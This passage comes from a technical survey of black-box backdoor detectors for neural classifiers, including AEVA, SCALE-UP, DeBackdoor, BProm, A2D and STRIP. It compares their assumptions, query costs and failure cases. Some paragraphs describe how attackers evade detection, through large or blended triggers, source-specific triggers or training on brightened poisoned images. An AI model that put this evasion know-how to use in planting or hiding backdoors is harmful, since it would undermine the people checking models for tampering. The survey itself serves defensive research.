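| TrojViT | DeiT | 85.0% | 42.0% | 0.74 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 91.8% | 65.0% | 0.66 |

SCALE-UP still caught most of the poisoned images, but it wrongly flagged clean ones more often, especially on CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the internet. SCALE-UP relies on brightening to change the network's prediction for a clean image. CLIP has seen so many kinds of photograph that it may still recognise an overexposed dog as a dog. If so, the problem will grow as classifiers improve.

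SCALE-UP also works less well when some classes have many more training images than others. Most experiments use about the same number for every class, but real datasets are often imbalanced. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors at several levels of imbalance. With balanced classes, SCALE-UP caught 79% of poisoned images and flagged 21% of clean ones, averaged over ten test cases. At the highest level of imbalance, it flagged about 25% of each, which is no better than picking images at random. One possible reason is that a network trained mostly on one class predicts that class when an image is hard to recognise. Poisoned images would then lose the target label when brightened, while clean images of the common class would keep theirs.

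For sound, the equivalent of brightening is turning up the volume. *STEP* (2026) tested this on a network that recognises speakers by voice, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was between 0.4999 and 0.5005 for all seven attacks. According to *STEP*, scaling strengthens a trigger only if the system normalises all inputs by the same fixed amounts, as image classifiers usually do. A system that adjusts each recording to a standard volume would cancel the change, so every copy would keep its label. Every recording would then get the same score, and these ties would make the AUROC 0.5.

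Tied scores also made SCALE-UP useless in a test on GUI agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *IDEA* (2026) set each detector's threshold on 1,000 clean steps, aiming for false alarms on no more than 1% of them. For every agent, SCALE-UP's threshold was the highest possible score. No step can score above that, so the detector never raised an alarm, even when a trigger was on the screen.

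## How do the assumptions and failures of AEVA and SCALE-UP compare?

AEVA tests a model before deployment and identifies the suspected target label, so the defender can reject a model that fails the test. SCALE-UP tests individual images while the model is in use. It doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor, so it can detect an attack only as it happens. When SCALE-UP flags an image, the defender can discard the image and try to trace who sent it, but the model stays in service.

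Neither method recovers the trigger. AEVA comes closer, because the peaks in its adversarial maps show roughly where a small patch goes. Guo and colleagues add up one map per class to make a picture that shows how much each pixel matters, but not whether the trigger is light or dark there. SCALE-UP doesn't locate the trigger, but a correctly flagged image contains it, so someone who compares several may spot a visible patch. Guo and colleagues warn in the SCALE-UP paper that filtering inputs leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before.

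### What each method assumes

AEVA needs a trigger that occupies a few fixed pixels and works on images of every class. SCALE-UP sets no limit on the trigger's size or position, but the model must keep giving the target label as the poisoned image gets brighter.

The number of target labels affects only AEVA, which compares labels with one another and looks for an outlier. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers can't use many targets, citing a Neural Cleanse result in which a face recogniser could not keep both its accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR) once more than 15.6% of its labels were targets. That limit evidently doesn't hold everywhere, since SCALE-UP was tested on CIFAR-10 networks in which all ten labels are targets.

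AEVA needs 40 correctly labelled images of each class, or 400 in total for CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP can run without any, although the defender then has to guess a threshold.

Both methods need a strong backdoor. The attack success rate was at least 96% in AEVA's tests and at least 97% in SCALE-UP's main tests.

### Why a high success rate isn't enough

A high ASR doesn't guarantee that either method will work. Both assume the network has learned the trigger so strongly that it outweighs everything else in the picture by a wide margin. The ASR doesn't measure that margin, because the attack succeeds whether the trigger puts "aeroplane" ahead of "dog" by 0.1 or by 10. The blended attack that Hou and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 99.9%, yet SCALE-UP's AUROC on it was only 0.644.

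The same assumption enters both theories through one formula. In the kernel classifier that both papers analyse, the probability of the target label is

(T + P) / (C + P)

where P is the image's total similarity to the poisoned training images, C is its similarity to all the clean ones, and T is the part of C that comes from the target class. When P is much larger than C, the fraction is close to 1 and the clean images hardly matter.

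AEVA's Lemma 3 makes P large by letting the number of poisoned images grow without limit, and Lemma 2 does the equivalent for a linear model. SCALE-UP's Theorem 1 requires P to exceed C for a brightened poisoned image, and ensures this by assuming as many poisoned training images as clean ones. Both theories therefore make the trigger dominant by assuming more poisoning than any attacker needs.

Real networks can learn a dominant trigger from much less poisoned data, probably because a patch is so easy to learn. It looks the same in every poisoned image, while dogs differ from one another. Standard training also keeps pushing the training label's score further above the others after the prediction is right, so the patch's influence can keep growing. SCALE-UP's result at 0.4% poisoning supports this explanation, since its AUROC was still above 0.95 on the patched images that fooled the model.

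Some backdoors involve no poisoned training images. In the subnet replacement attack, the attacker edits a narrow part of a trained network so that it responds to the trigger. P is zero in this case, so neither method's theory applies. Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.580 for SCALE-UP on this attack.

AEVA and SCALE-UP also both need the trigger to dominate, but AEVA depends on how much a single pixel matters, while SCALE-UP depends on how much the whole trigger matters. In a linear classifier with no constant term, for example, the trigger might add 10 to the lead of "aeroplane" over "dog" while the rest of the picture subtracts 4, leaving "aeroplane" ahead by 6.

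- If the trigger is a uniform 4×4 patch, each of its 16 pixels contributes 0.625. If no pixel elsewhere contributes more than 0.05, the patch stands out clearly on AEVA's map.
- If it is a uniform 16×16 patch, each of its 256 pixels contributes only 0.039, and the patch no longer stands out.

For SCALE-UP the two patches are equivalent. The lead is 10 − 4 = 6 in both cases, and tripling the brightness raises it to 30 − 12 = 18, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum. (This covers only the poisoned images. SCALE-UP also needs clean images to lose their labels, which a classifier this simple doesn't explain.)

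### The two methods on the same ten cases

The table compares the two methods on ten kinds of backdoor. Percentages are the share of models that AEVA judged correctly, and decimals are AUROCs. "Measured" means someone ran the test, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works or from a related test. For AEVA, the measured results come from Guo and colleagues, except for warping, which Popovic and colleagues tested. For SCALE-UP, the measured results also include those of Hou and colleagues, Pal and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues.

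| Case | AEVA | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 87–97% (measured) | 0.65–0.97 (measured) |
| Large patch | Fails above 14×14 pixels in a 64×64 image (measured) | Above 0.93 (measured) |
| White patch | Should work if the patch is small (inferred) | Should fail on bright backgrounds (inferred) |
| Blended full-image trigger | Should fail (inferred) | 0.50–0.77 (measured) |
| Warping | Close to 0.5 (measured) | 0.67–0.92 on CIFAR-10 (measured) |
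| Several triggers for one label | 48% with three triggers, or 88% when adding the five highest values (measured) | Little affected (measured) |
| Many target labels | Fails above three labels in ten (measured) | At least 0.883 with every label a target (measured) |
| Trigger that works on one source class | Should fail (inferred) | 0.614 in one study, 0.971 in the original (measured) |
| Low ASR | Should get worse (inferred) | Above 0.95 for a patch, 0.467 for warping (measured) |
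| Simple data set | Should work on traffic signs, unclear on digits (inferred) | About 0.70 on traffic signs (measured) |

Small differences between the columns are not meaningful because the networks differed. Guo and colleagues trained the AEVA networks on randomly altered copies of the images, but trained most of the SCALE-UP networks without such copies. The range for SCALE-UP on small patches is also wide, and its lower end comes from Huang and colleagues, who measured 0.742 and 0.651 on two kinds of network trained on Tiny ImageNet.

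The linear example explains why large patches defeat AEVA but not SCALE-UP. A similar explanation applies when several triggers share one target label. With three patches in different places, the perturbation that AEVA computes can spread over all three, which lowers the peak. But a poisoned image needs only one patch, and the others don't weaken its effect. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that such networks have learned to respond to triggers in general, which may also be true.

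AEVA should handle white patches better than SCALE-UP because it measures the size of the change at each pixel, so a light patch should produce as high a peak as a dark one. SCALE-UP can miss a white patch because pixel values are capped at maximum brightness, and scaling can make the background as bright as the patch. Pal and colleagues show poisoned images in which the trigger merged with the background and the model stopped predicting the target label. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

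A warping trigger has no fixed pixels where AEVA's perturbation could concentrate. SCALE-UP doesn't need fixed pixels, which may be why it does better than guessing, but its results on CIFAR-10 vary too much between studies for a defender to rely on it.

SCALE-UP is weaker on simple data sets because clean images also keep their labels when brightened. Hou and colleagues report that its AUROC averages about 0.70 over seven attacks on German traffic signs. AEVA doesn't brighten images, and the 43 kinds of sign would give it more labels to compare than CIFAR-10 does, which should make its outlier test steadier. AEVA's performance on handwritten digits is less certain because a single stroke can turn one digit into another, so even a clean network may produce perturbations concentrated on a few pixels.

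### What each method costs

On CIFAR-10, one gradient step of AEVA takes 720,000 queries. SCALE-UP sends five extra queries per image, so it could test 144,000 images with the same number, about two weeks of traffic for a service that receives 10,000 images a day. A full AEVA scan probably takes 7 to 18 million queries, enough to run SCALE-UP on that service for between five months and a year.

The gap widens as the number of labels grows, while SCALE-UP still needs only five extra queries per image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, one AEVA gradient step takes as many queries as running SCALE-UP on 64 million images. If the defender uses images from only eight classes, the equivalent is still 2.6 million images.

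AEVA scans each model only once, which favours it for a busy service that uses the same model for years. But the verdict applies only to the exact network scanned. If a provider retrains its model every month, the defender must repeat the scan each time, and a customer who sees only labels may not know that the model has changed. SCALE-UP needs no new preparation unless the defender uses the version that corrects for differences between classes. Preparing that version takes 6,000 queries per model on CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class.

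False alarms are probably a bigger drawback of SCALE-UP than queries, however. In Hou and colleagues' test with a BadNets trigger, it flagged about a third of clean images. At 10,000 images a day, an operator would have to handle more than 3,000 false alarms daily. AEVA wrongly flags about one in 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Replacing a wrongly flagged model can be expensive, but it happens only once.

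### Using AEVA at acceptance and SCALE-UP in service

The two methods fail in different places, so a defender could consider using both. The defender would use AEVA to decide which models to accept and SCALE-UP to check the images those models receive. SCALE-UP would cover three of AEVA's worst weaknesses: large patches, several triggers for one label and many target labels. It would also stop some warped images. AEVA, in turn, could reject a model whose trigger is a small white patch, which SCALE-UP may miss against a bright sky.

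The gain is smaller for the small triggers that AEVA handles well. Suppose a company tests 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, of which 100 have a backdoor with a small trigger. At the rates in AEVA's own tests, it rejects about 92 of the 100, along with 41 of the 900 clean models. The company then runs SCALE-UP on the 867 models it accepts, but only eight of them have a backdoor, and every alarm on the other 859 is false.

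It is uncertain how well SCALE-UP protects those eight models. In Pal and colleagues' tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, it caught 57% of poisoned images on average, but the rate varied widely between networks. If its errors were unrelated to AEVA's, about 43% of poisoned images sent to the eight models would go undetected. But both methods need a dominant trigger, so SCALE-UP may do badly on the same models that AEVA misses. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues ran AEVA on their networks, so we can't tell from their results whether the two methods fail on the same models.

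Huang and colleagues would avoid the false alarms by testing inputs only after a model-level test has found a backdoor. This rule suits a model-level test that misses very few backdoors. Using AEVA as that test would leave the eight models it missed unprotected, along with nearly every model with a warping trigger or a large patch, and so lose most of the benefit of having two methods. A defender worried about those attacks has to run SCALE-UP even on models that pass AEVA, and accept the false alarms.

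If AEVA finds a backdoor but the company must keep the model anyway, SCALE-UP needs to check only the images that get the label AEVA named, because a successful attack always produces the target label. If the target is "aeroplane" and all ten classes are equally common, the share of clean images that SCALE-UP flags falls from about 33% to about 7% in the BadNets test. But the company could stop the attack completely by refusing every "aeroplane" answer, which would reject 10% of clean images. Using SCALE-UP instead spares only about 27% of the real aeroplanes from rejection, and only 6% with ISSBA. With 200 equally common labels, refusing one of them rejects just 0.5% of clean images. SCALE-UP therefore adds little once AEVA has found the right label, at least when there is only one target.

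Some backdoors should get past both methods. A source-specific trigger, such as a patch that works only on dogs, doesn't override the rest of the image. A blended trigger is too spread out for AEVA and often too faint to keep working when SCALE-UP brightens the image, although adding noise to clean images exposes some of these backdoors. Blending is more worrying because it is one of the oldest attacks and needs no special training.

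An attacker can also aim at both methods deliberately. To evade SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues added a third term to the training error:

error on brightened poisoned images, with their original labels

The network then gives the target label only at normal brightness. Training on this term is the same as training on extra images, so an attacker who can only insert images into the training set could do it too. AEVA would probably still find the backdoor if the patch is small, because the new term doesn't spread the trigger over more pixels. A patch larger than 14×14 should evade both AEVA and SCALE-UP. Mild random noise greatly lowers the attack's success rate, so the defender could add noise to every image before classifying it.

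SCALE-UP's false alarms might reveal some of the backdoors that AEVA misses. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged 77% of clean images from the target class and 28% of those from other classes. For the blended trigger, the rates were 54% and 20%. A defender could run SCALE-UP on the 400 clean images that AEVA already requires and look for a label whose images are flagged unusually often. This would take 2,400 queries, while a single gradient step of AEVA takes 300 times as many. Hou and colleagues reported these rates to measure false alarms and did not test whether they could identify a backdoored model. The target class in these tests was "aeroplane", and even a clean network may keep assigning that label to aeroplane images as they are brightened. The idea would need testing on clean models, and on backdoored models with other targets, before anyone could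 rely on it.

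## Which other methods judge a whole model from its answers?

Several other detectors test a whole model, and some find backdoors that AEVA misses, such as those triggered by warping the image or by a pattern that covers all of it. Most of these detectors need the model's probability for each label, and some also need extra models or a description of the triggers to look for.

### DeepInspect and B3D

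Chen, Fu and colleagues presented DeepInspect in 2019 as a black-box detector. It trains a generator, a second neural network that produces a candidate trigger for any given label, and then looks for a label that needs an unusually small trigger. It doesn't need clean images because it first reconstructs substitute training data from the model. Guo and colleagues also describe DeepInspect as black-box in their overview of backdoor defences, provided the defender can send unlimited queries.

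That description is misleading because the standard way to train such a generator uses the classifier's exact gradients, and therefore its weights. Popovic and colleagues list only AEVA and B3D as earlier detectors that can check a single model before deployment using only queries. DeepInspect is also no longer a strong white-box method. Fares and Nandakumar left it out of their tests in *Attack To Defend*, a 2024 paper on another detector, because a newer method clearly outperforms it.

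B3D, which Dong and colleagues published in 2021, does work from queries. Like Neural Cleanse, it looks for a small mask and pattern that send clean images to one label, but it estimates the gradient from the model's probabilities. The technique is called natural evolution strategies, and its basic formula is

g = (F(θ + σ · u₁) · u₁ + … + F(θ + σ · u_N) · u_N) / (σ · N)

Here θ is the list of numbers describing the candidate trigger, each u is a random noise pattern, and σ is a small step size. The search minimises F, the average error over the clean images plus a penalty for the size of the mask. Noise patterns that raise F get more weight, so g points towards higher F and the search steps in the opposite direction.

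Suppose the defender adds and then subtracts each of two noise patterns, scaled by σ = 0.1. The first pattern gives errors of 3.88 and 3.92, so the slope along it is (3.88 − 3.92) / 0.2 = −0.2. The second gives 3.70 and 4.10, a slope of −2. The search therefore moves ten times as far along the second pattern as along the first.

AEVA's estimate has the same form, with +1 or −1 in place of F. Unlike AEVA, B3D doesn't need images close to the boundary between classes, so it can search for one trigger that works on all the images. The same technique can handle a mask whose entries are only on or off, by searching over the probability that each entry is on.

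Probabilities make B3D's search easier but don't change what it looks for. Huang and colleagues describe it as effective mainly for patches. Popovic and colleagues found that it did better than guessing on WaNet only for handwritten digits. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) argues more broadly that methods which reconstruct triggers rely on restrictive assumptions and so work in only a small share of cases.

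### REStore and rare events

REStore, by Le Roux and colleagues, builds a filter that removes triggers from incoming images. It first assesses whether the model has a backdoor and reconstructs the trigger, so it can also judge a model.

They treat a working trigger as a rare event. If a defender puts random patches on clean images, hardly any patch will make the model classify them all as "aeroplane", but such a patch should be much more common in a backdoored model than in a clean one. These patches are hard to find because they are so rare.

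Suppose the trigger is a 4×4 square of black and white pixels in a known position. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible squares, so random guessing takes 65,536 tries on average. REStore uses importance splitting, which divides the search into easier stages. If the probability of "aeroplane" rises with each pixel that matches the trigger, the defender can draw random squares, keep those that give the highest probability, make altered copies of them, and repeat the process with a higher probability cutoff.

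| Matching pixels | Share of squares from the previous level that qualify |
|---|---|
| At least 10 | 22.7% |
| At least 12 | 16.9% |
| At least 13 | 27.7% |
| At least 14 | 19.7% |
| At least 15 | 12.4% |
| All 16 | 5.9% |

The six shares still multiply to 1 in 65,536, but no single stage is hard. With 100 squares per level, the defender examines 600 squares and can expect about six complete triggers at the end. In practice the defender needs more than 600 trials, because the copies at each level must be varied enough to represent all the squares that qualify. If each new square takes 20 small random changes, the total is about 12,000 trials, which is still less than a fifth of what guessing takes.

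Splitting saves more queries over random guessing as the event gets rarer. According to Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, the number of queries needed for an event of probability p grows in proportion to 1/p for random guessing and to log(1/p) for a version of splitting that replaces only the worst sample in each round. Furon applied that version to a related question, whether random noise makes a network misclassify an ImageNet photograph with a probability above 10^−15. The test took between 1,037 and 1,537 queries per photograph on average, depending on the network and the noise level.

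Splitting helps only if partly correct triggers produce a partial response. If a network ignored every square with fewer than 16 matching pixels, all wrong squares would look equally bad, and the defender could only guess. Ordinary poisoning probably doesn't produce such a network, since nothing in the training data trains it to ignore a damaged trigger. An attacker who controls training could add examples that do.

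Le Roux and colleagues report that REStore can work from raw scores, probabilities or just the predicted label. Labels give a much coarser signal. A defender could count how many of 100 clean images the model labels "aeroplane" when a candidate patch is added, but the count would be zero for most random patches, so the defender could not rank them. The search can start only once some patches work on a few images.

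REStore's developers tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a collection of faces. In the talk *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025), one of the developers, lists a true positive rate above 95%, a false positive rate below 3% and a running time of about 50 seconds per model. It is unclear from the slide whether the rates are calculated over models or images. The accompanying examples include digits and faces with WaNet triggers, a type on which AEVA performs close to chance.

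### DeBackdoor

DeBackdoor also searches for a working trigger, but the defender first specifies the type of trigger. For a patch, the search varies its position, size, shape and colours. For WaNet, it varies the small grid of displacements that determines the warp. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which detects the threats on its list and may miss a new one.

The natural measure of a candidate trigger is its ASR, but a small improvement usually flips no labels and so leaves the ASR unchanged. DeBackdoor replaces the ASR with a smoothed version:

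smoothed ASR = average over the clean images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · δ))

Here δ is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. Suppose an image with the candidate trigger has probabilities of 0.30 for the target label, "aeroplane", and 0.60 for "dog", so δ = −0.30. A better trigger changes them to 0.40 and 0.55, so δ = −0.15. The model still predicts "dog", so the ASR doesn't change. With λ = 5, however, the image's contribution to the smoothed ASR rises from 0.18 to 0.32, so the search can detect the improvement.

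Popovic and colleagues report λ = 0.6 as the best setting, but that doesn't fit their other figures. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with λ = 0.6 the smoothed ASR can't exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. Yet they report scores of up to 99.9% and flag a model when its score exceeds 95%. δ may instead be a difference between the network's raw scores, which can be much larger than 1. Anyone reimplementing DeBackdoor would need to check this in the published code.

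The search itself uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes one small random change at a time, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no single change improves. How often it accepts a worse trigger depends on a "temperature" that falls during the search:

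T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where k is the current step, s is the total number of steps and ε controls the rate of cooling. With ε = 100 and 10,000 steps, the temperature is 0.98 at the first step, 0.49 at step 100, 0.08 at step 1,000 and 0 at the end. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing finds the best solution if it runs long enough. Those proofs don't guarantee success in 10,000 steps, so the evidence that this is enough comes from their experiments.

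DeBackdoor needs only 32 clean images. It tests each new trigger on all 32, so 10,000 steps take 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for CIFAR-10's ten labels. The estimate for AEVA is 7 to 18 million, but DeBackdoor's total covers only one kind of trigger. DeBackdoor's query count grows in proportion to the number of labels, while AEVA's grows with the square of that number. On a graphics card, the patch search took about 66 seconds per label for a CIFAR-10 network, or 11 minutes for all ten.

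On the Trojan Detection Challenge models, DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean from backdoored models for all blended triggers, and for patch triggers on every data set except handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.9. Its AUROC was also 1 for WaNet and LIRA, but the margins were very different. The table gives the average score of the best trigger found when each attack had one target label.

| Attack | Data set | Clean models | Backdoored models |
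|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 28.8% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | Traffic signs | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| WaNet | Digits | 48.1% | 99.9% |
| LIRA | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 75.0% |
| LIRA | Traffic signs | 10.2% | 93.4% |
| LIRA | Digits | 16.0% | 98.6% |

Even with a perfect AUROC, the defender has to choose a threshold in advance. At the standard threshold of 95%, DeBackdoor would miss at least a fifth of the LIRA models on CIFAR-10, and probably most of them, since their average is 75.0%. A threshold of 60% would catch more, but a defender with a single model has no way to know that.

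DeBackdoor tests each label's score separately, so multiple target labels don't mask one another, which they do in AEVA's outlier test. To find an all-to-all or source-specific backdoor, the defender runs the search on images of one class at a time. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs of source and target labels, so running the full patch search on all of them would take 28.8 million queries. In source-specific tests, DeBackdoor detected 74% to 100% of backdoored models, depending on the trigger and data set, and flagged at most 4% of clean ones. It also detected every backdoored model whose trigger was a natural feature of the picture, such as a green meadow behind a ram.

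The comparison with white-box detectors in those tests is less reliable because Popovic and colleagues took most of the competing figures from an earlier paper. One of those detectors, DF-TND, detected none of the CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) measured 98.3% accuracy for DF-TND on small CIFAR-10 patches in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*.

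More searching can't remove the limit seen on handwritten digits, because the largest patches in the challenge can redraw a digit. On clean models, the searches put their patches in the middle of the image, over the digit, and every wrongly identified target was the digit 8, which is easy to draw over others. As the permitted patch gets larger, even a clean model's best trigger approaches a 100% success rate. The defender therefore has to limit the size of the patches, and may miss a backdoor with a larger trigger.

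### BProm

BProm, by Huang and colleagues, tests how well the suspected model can learn a new task, rather than searching for a trigger. The model learns the task through visual prompting, which reuses a classifier without changing its weights. To make a photograph classifier read handwritten digits, for example, the defender shrinks each digit, puts it in the middle of a photograph-sized frame and fills the border with noise. The defender then adjusts this border, which becomes the prompt, until the classifier gives one chosen label to every 3, another to every 4, and so on.

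Huang and colleagues expect this to work badly on a backdoored model. The trigger can move any image into the target label's region of input space, so that region borders the regions of all the other labels. This should make it harder to fit a new task whose classes have a more ordinary arrangement. In their tests, prompted accuracy for CIFAR-10 models fell from 32.9% with one target label to 24.3% with two and 23.4% with three. More target labels therefore strengthen BProm's signal but weaken AEVA's.

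Accuracy alone can't settle the matter, since a poorly trained clean model may also adapt badly. BProm therefore learns what to look for from examples:

1. The defender trains about 20 small "shadow" models, some clean and some with a backdoor planted by the defender.
2. The defender learns a prompt for each shadow model, using ordinary gradients.
3. The defender learns a prompt for the suspected model from queries alone. The program tries many random prompts, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them.
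4. Each prompted model classifies the same set of test images. The defender joins the resulting probabilities into one long list per model.
5. A second classifier, trained on the shadow models' lists, labels the suspected model clean or backdoored.

The defender needs clean images from the model's own task, between 1% and 10% of the test set. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 to 1,000 images, compared with AEVA's 400. The defender also needs a labelled data set for the new task, but can use a public one. The shadow models are trained only on the few clean images, while the model they stand in for was probably trained on 50,000, so they must be much weaker classifiers. It is therefore rather surprising that what is learned from them also applies to that model.

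They evidently transfer in these tests. BProm achieved an AUROC of 1.0 for both BadNets and blended triggers on CIFAR-10. MNTD, an older detector that also learns from shadow models, used 256 of them and achieved 0.92 and 0.955, respectively. BProm needs fewer shadow models because it looks for an effect that Huang and colleagues expect from any backdoor, so they plant only one kind of backdoor in the shadow models.

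The new task in these experiments was STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Nine of those classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so adapting a CIFAR-10 model to STL-10 is unusually easy. Traffic signs have little in common with STL-10, and a simplified version of BProm with a single shadow model had a lower F1 score for them (0.75) than for CIFAR-10 (0.81). The F1 score accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

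Almost all of BProm's queries go into learning the suspected model's prompt. The total depends on how many candidate prompts the defender tries and how many images each prompt is tried on. If each round tries 50 prompts on 100 images, 200 rounds take a million queries. Unlike AEVA and DeBackdoor, BProm doesn't repeat the search for each label, so testing a model with 200 labels doesn't necessarily take more queries than testing one with ten.

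### Attack To Defend

Attack To Defend (A2D) needs only predicted labels and can use as few as 200 queries. It relies on the idea that a backdoor makes a network easier to fool with adversarial perturbations of any kind.

Fares and Nandakumar first train a clean reference network on 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. They have this network's weights, so they can compute perturbations with exact gradients. They increase the strength of the perturbations until the reference network gets almost everything wrong, and then send the same altered images to the suspected model. Its sensitivity is

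(accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / accuracy on clean images

Suppose the suspected model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly but only 27 of their altered versions. Its sensitivity is (0.90 − 0.27) / 0.90 = 0.7. Fares and Nandakumar found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all their data sets. The test needs at least 100 altered images and their clean originals, so it takes at least 200 queries, a tiny fraction of the number an AEVA scan takes.

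On CIFAR-10, A2D correctly classified 93% of models for patch triggers, 86.6% for blended triggers, 100% for WaNet and ISSBA, and 95% for IAD and the label-consistent attack. The trigger's size and visibility reportedly didn't affect whether A2D could detect it.

These results are probably too optimistic. Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that minimised false alarms, apparently using the same models they reported results for. Their figures for WaNet on CIFAR-10 also conflict. A2D caught every backdoored model and flagged no clean one, which requires an AUROC of 1, but they list 0.969. The attacks also poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data. That much poisoning may make a network fragile for reasons that wouldn't apply if only 0.5% were poisoned.

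The two researchers recorded which neurons changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and which changed most when they added an adversarial perturbation. The two sets overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, which is some direct evidence that the perturbation exploits the backdoor's shortcut.

AEVA relies on the same shortcut, but its result depends on where the perturbations fall on the image. A2D only counts how many perturbations fool the suspected model, so a large trigger or a warp doesn't hide the signal. But A2D can't identify the target label. It also compares each model with a fixed threshold, whereas AEVA compares a model's labels with one another, so a clean model that is fragile for some other reason could fail A2D's test.

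Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the shape of a perturbation can matter. Using exact gradients, they looked for a label that the model gave to perturbed images unusually often. Weak perturbations over the whole image exposed blended triggers but not patches, while strong perturbations in a 2×2 corner exposed patches but not blended triggers. If the same pattern held for A2D, which perturbs the whole image, it should detect blended triggers more easily than patches. It did on handwritten digits, at 99.6% against 94.6%, but the order was reversed on CIFAR-10. A model's general sensitivity to perturbation is evidently a different signal from a tendency to give perturbed images one particular label. A defender using A2D already has the labels of the altered images, and could check without further queries whether one label is unusually common.

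An attacker can try to evade A2D by training the model to resist adversarial perturbations. When Fares and Nandakumar did this, the backdoor's attack success rate dropped substantially, because training the network to ignore small changes conflicted with training it to respond to the trigger.

### Which of AEVA's limits each method removes

AEVA requires a small trigger and few target labels, but it needs only the model's predicted labels, not its confidence scores. The table compares the other methods on these three points. "Probably" marks an inference from how the method works.

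| Method | Works on large or full-image triggers | Works with many target labels | Needs only labels | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | Probably not | Probably not | No | The model's weights |
| B3D | Mostly not | Probably not | No | Probabilities |
| REStore | Yes, in examples | Unclear | Yes | Partial triggers that partly work |
| DeBackdoor | Yes, within a size limit | Yes | No | Probabilities and a list of trigger types |
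| BProm | Yes | Probably | No | Probabilities, about 20 shadow models and a second data set |
| A2D | Yes | Probably | Yes | 2% of the training data and a threshold set on other models |

DeBackdoor and BProm are usually better choices than AEVA for a defender who can obtain probabilities. DeBackdoor produces a working trigger, which the defender can check by putting it on new images. If the trigger is small, it is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an anomaly index. BProm is the better choice when the defender can't guess what the trigger looks like, but its result comes from a trained classifier and is harder to check.

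If the model returns only labels, the options are AEVA, REStore and A2D. A2D takes so few queries that a defender who has the clean images could run it before every AEVA scan. If A2D flags a model that AEVA passes, the model may have a backdoor with a large trigger or many targets, or it may only be fragile, and neither method can distinguish these cases.

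## Which other methods judge a single input by how stable its prediction is?

SCALE-UP is one of several input-level detectors that alter the input or the network and check whether the prediction changes. They differ mainly in what they alter. STRIP blends the image with other images, TeCo corrupts it with noise, blur or fog, and IBD-PSC changes the network's weights instead. Most assume that a prediction caused by a trigger is more stable than one based on ordinary image content. But some triggers are more easily disrupted than the rest of the image, and a few detectors check for that too.

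### STRIP: blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the oldest of these methods. The defender blends the incoming image with each of about 100 clean images and looks at the probabilities the model gives for each blend. In the paper's main example, a network that reads handwritten digits has a small square as its trigger and 7 as its target label. Blending a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produces four images, and the network's predictions for them vary. If the 8 carries the square, the network labels all four blends 7.

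STRIP measures the network's uncertainty about each blend by its entropy:

H = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + … + p_M · log₂ p_M)

Here p₁ to p_M are the probabilities of the M labels. If a blend gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for three digits, its entropy is 1.5. If the trigger pushes one label to 0.99 and leaves 0.01 for another, the entropy is 0.08. STRIP averages H over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

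This score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted labels. Suppose a very confident network labels the four blends of a clean 8 as 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with a probability of 1. All four labels differ, but the average entropy is 0, so STRIP flags the image. A defender who sees only labels could instead compute the entropy of the list of labels, which would be 2 for four different digits and 0 for four 7s.

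To set the threshold, the defender computes the score for clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and picks the value that 1% of clean images should fall below. At that setting, STRIP caught every poisoned image in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85% of poisoned images, although according to the paper's text the figure is below 1% in all cases. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the entropy test to text and audio.

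STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image and still works when the image is blended with others. A source-specific trigger violates the first assumption because it works only on images from certain classes, and blending makes those classes harder to recognise. When Gao and colleagues trained a trigger that worked on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they concluded that STRIP appeared ineffective without examples of poisoned images.

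Faint triggers violate the second assumption. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, measured an AUROC of 0.395 for STRIP on WaNet and 0.364 on ISSBA. (Hou and colleagues list the same 0.364, along with the same F1 score, so this may be one measurement rather than two.)

STRIP's results on blended triggers conflict. It made no errors when Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into CIFAR-10 images, and Pal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.996. Liu and colleagues got 0.726, and Hou and colleagues only 0.453. Pal and colleagues tested on training images, which may have raised their score, but that doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' result.

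### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

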